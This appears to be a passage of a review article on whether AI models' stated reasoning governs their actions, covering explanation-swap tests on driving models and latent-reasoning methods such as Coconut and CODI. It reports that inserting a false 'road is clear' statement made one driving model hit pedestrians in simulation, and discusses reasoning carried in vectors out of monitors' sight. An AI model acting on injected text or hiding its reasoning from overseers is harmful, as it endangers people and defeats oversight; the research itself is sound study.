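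Training with explanations improved driving, but that does not prove that the explanations guide the trajectory either. On difficult scenes, it reduced the error of the best of six predicted trajectories from 0.994 to 0.868 metres. In 75 simulated scenarios, the share in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%. The explanations may have guided each trajectory, or learning to write them may have improved the network's internal vectors, which would help even if the action expert made little use of the words. Engineers have a practical reason to find out, because writing the explanations takes 70 of the 99 milliseconds the model needs for each output.

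A later and much larger version, Alpamayo 2 Super, has a 32-billion-parameter network for reasoning and a 2-billion-parameter action expert. NVIDIA says the model's written reasoning gives insight into why it made a decision. The accompanying results include a score of 0.433 for the quality of the reasoning, compared with 0.502 for GPT-5.5, but no measure of whether the reasoning affects the trajectory or how well the two agree.

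### Swapping the explanation

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) tested how a driving model's written explanation affects its planned trajectory. They replaced the explanation with another text, kept everything else the same and measured how the trajectory changed. When they put the model's own text back in as a control, the trajectory did not change. They compared Alpamayo-R1 and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, with another driving model, ORION, in the CARLA simulator.

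ORION looked more faithful at first. Its stated intention matched its planned speed 74 to 100% of the time, depending on the situation. Alpamayo 1.5 dropped to 13% at medium range from a stopped car in its lane. Alpamayo often slowed early and then held a very low speed while its text still called for braking. Replacing the text on an empty road reversed the picture:

| Model | Inserted text | Average change in planned distance |
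|---|---|---|
| ORION, 3 seconds ahead | A text it had written before braking | −0.44 m |
| ORION, 3 seconds ahead | The same words in random order | −0.43 m |
| ORION, 3 seconds ahead | The word "depicts", repeated | −0.85 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, 2 seconds ahead | A reason to brake for a car | −0.39 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, 2 seconds ahead | A reason to brake for a pedestrian | −0.35 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, 2 seconds ahead | A reason to accelerate | +0.08 m |

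ORION's text affected its trajectory, but not through the meaning of the text, since scrambled words worked as well as sentences. Alpamayo's trajectory changed in the direction a reader of the text would expect. When the researchers kept inserting the text about a car, Alpamayo 1.5 was 20.1 metres behind its normal run after 5.9 seconds.

If a written explanation influences how the car drives, an error in it can cause a collision. In simulations with an obstacle on the road, Nguyen and colleagues inserted a false statement that the road was clear. Alpamayo 1.5 then hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It always stopped when the statement was not inserted. The statement made no difference when the obstacle was a stopped car. Alpamayo's text is thus more useful than ORION's for explaining a trajectory, but a mistake in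 it is more dangerous.

The effects were three to five times weaker in Alpamayo-R1 than in Alpamayo 1.5. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to the newer model's extra training for agreement. This is plausible, but Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger underlying model and more training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

Alpamayo learned from real driving, and CARLA's artificial images may have weakened its vision and made it rely more on text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the effect sizes for Alpamayo as upper bounds. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result on a scene from real recordings. Alpamayo 1.5 kept the same trajectory when it was given explanations that called for contradictory behaviour. Clearer images might account for some of this difference, but the trajectory didn't change under any of the settings used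 to mask parts of the input. The test covered only one scene, so it is still unknown how much Alpamayo depends on its text in real traffic.

Chembu and colleagues also asked 13 models what would change a car's behaviour in a given scene, such as whether it would still have proceeded if the light had been red. A model's accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with its trajectory error (−0.1), so how well a model answers may not indicate how well it drives.

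The evidence about ORION is firmer because a separate study supports it. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) finds that in ORION and another model, AutoVLA, the presence or wording of the text affects the trajectory more than its driving content does. The study also removed objects from the images. The models could update their explanations correctly, but the new trajectory didn't always follow the manoeuvre they described.

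### Reasoning without words

Researchers have also built models that reason without writing their steps down. An ordinary language model converts its final vector into token probabilities at each step, but adds only the chosen token to its input. If "left" has a probability of 0.5 and "right" 0.4, and the model picks "left", the input for the next step includes "left" but not the probabilities.

Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, skips the conversion to tokens. It feeds the final vector straight back in as the next input, as *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes. After a set number of these steps, the model returns to ordinary tokens to write its answer. The researchers train it by starting with written solutions and replacing the steps with vectors in stages until no written steps remain. In the multiplication example, a person would see the question,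 a few vectors in place of the 408, and the answer, 417.

Early results were mixed. With the small language model GPT-2, Coconut solved 34.1% of school mathematics problems, compared with 42.9% for written reasoning. On a logic task that required planning, Coconut scored 97.0% and written reasoning 77.5%. CODI, a 2025 method by Shen and colleagues, trains a model's vectors to match those of a version that writes its steps. At the size of GPT-2, it did about as well as written reasoning on similar mathematics problems. The 2026 study of Coconut and CODI used models of up to 4 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about the largest systems.

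People can sometimes recover reasoning steps that a model encodes in vectors instead of writing out. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) describes earlier work that converted these vectors into token probabilities. On correctly answered mathematics problems, the result of an intermediate step can appear among the five most likely tokens. The paper also cites a finding by Liang and Pan that such models encode intermediate states in tasks with fewer than three linked steps. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) finds a close match between the vectors and written steps, and calls the vectors faithful, compressed encodings of the reasoning.

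As with any probe, a close match shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) makes this objection in its title. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) proposes two stricter tests. If the vectors carry the reasoning, changing them should change the answer, and the model should still succeed on problems where shortcuts from its training data no longer work. The match may also result from the training method, because both Coconut and CODI learn from written steps. A model that learned only from final answers would be less likely to form vectors that correspond to sentences, and a network trained to describe those vectors might fill the gaps with guesses.

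This question has become more pressing because the Astra model reportedly uses looped transformers, which pass their vectors through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token (Fortune, 2026). A network with 60 layers and four passes, for example, could carry out 240 dependent steps between tokens instead of 60, so more of a calculation could happen without appearing in the text.

The safety experts quoted by Fortune feared that other companies would copy the loops and extend the technique until no readable steps remained, though they did not necessarily blame the loops for making Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.
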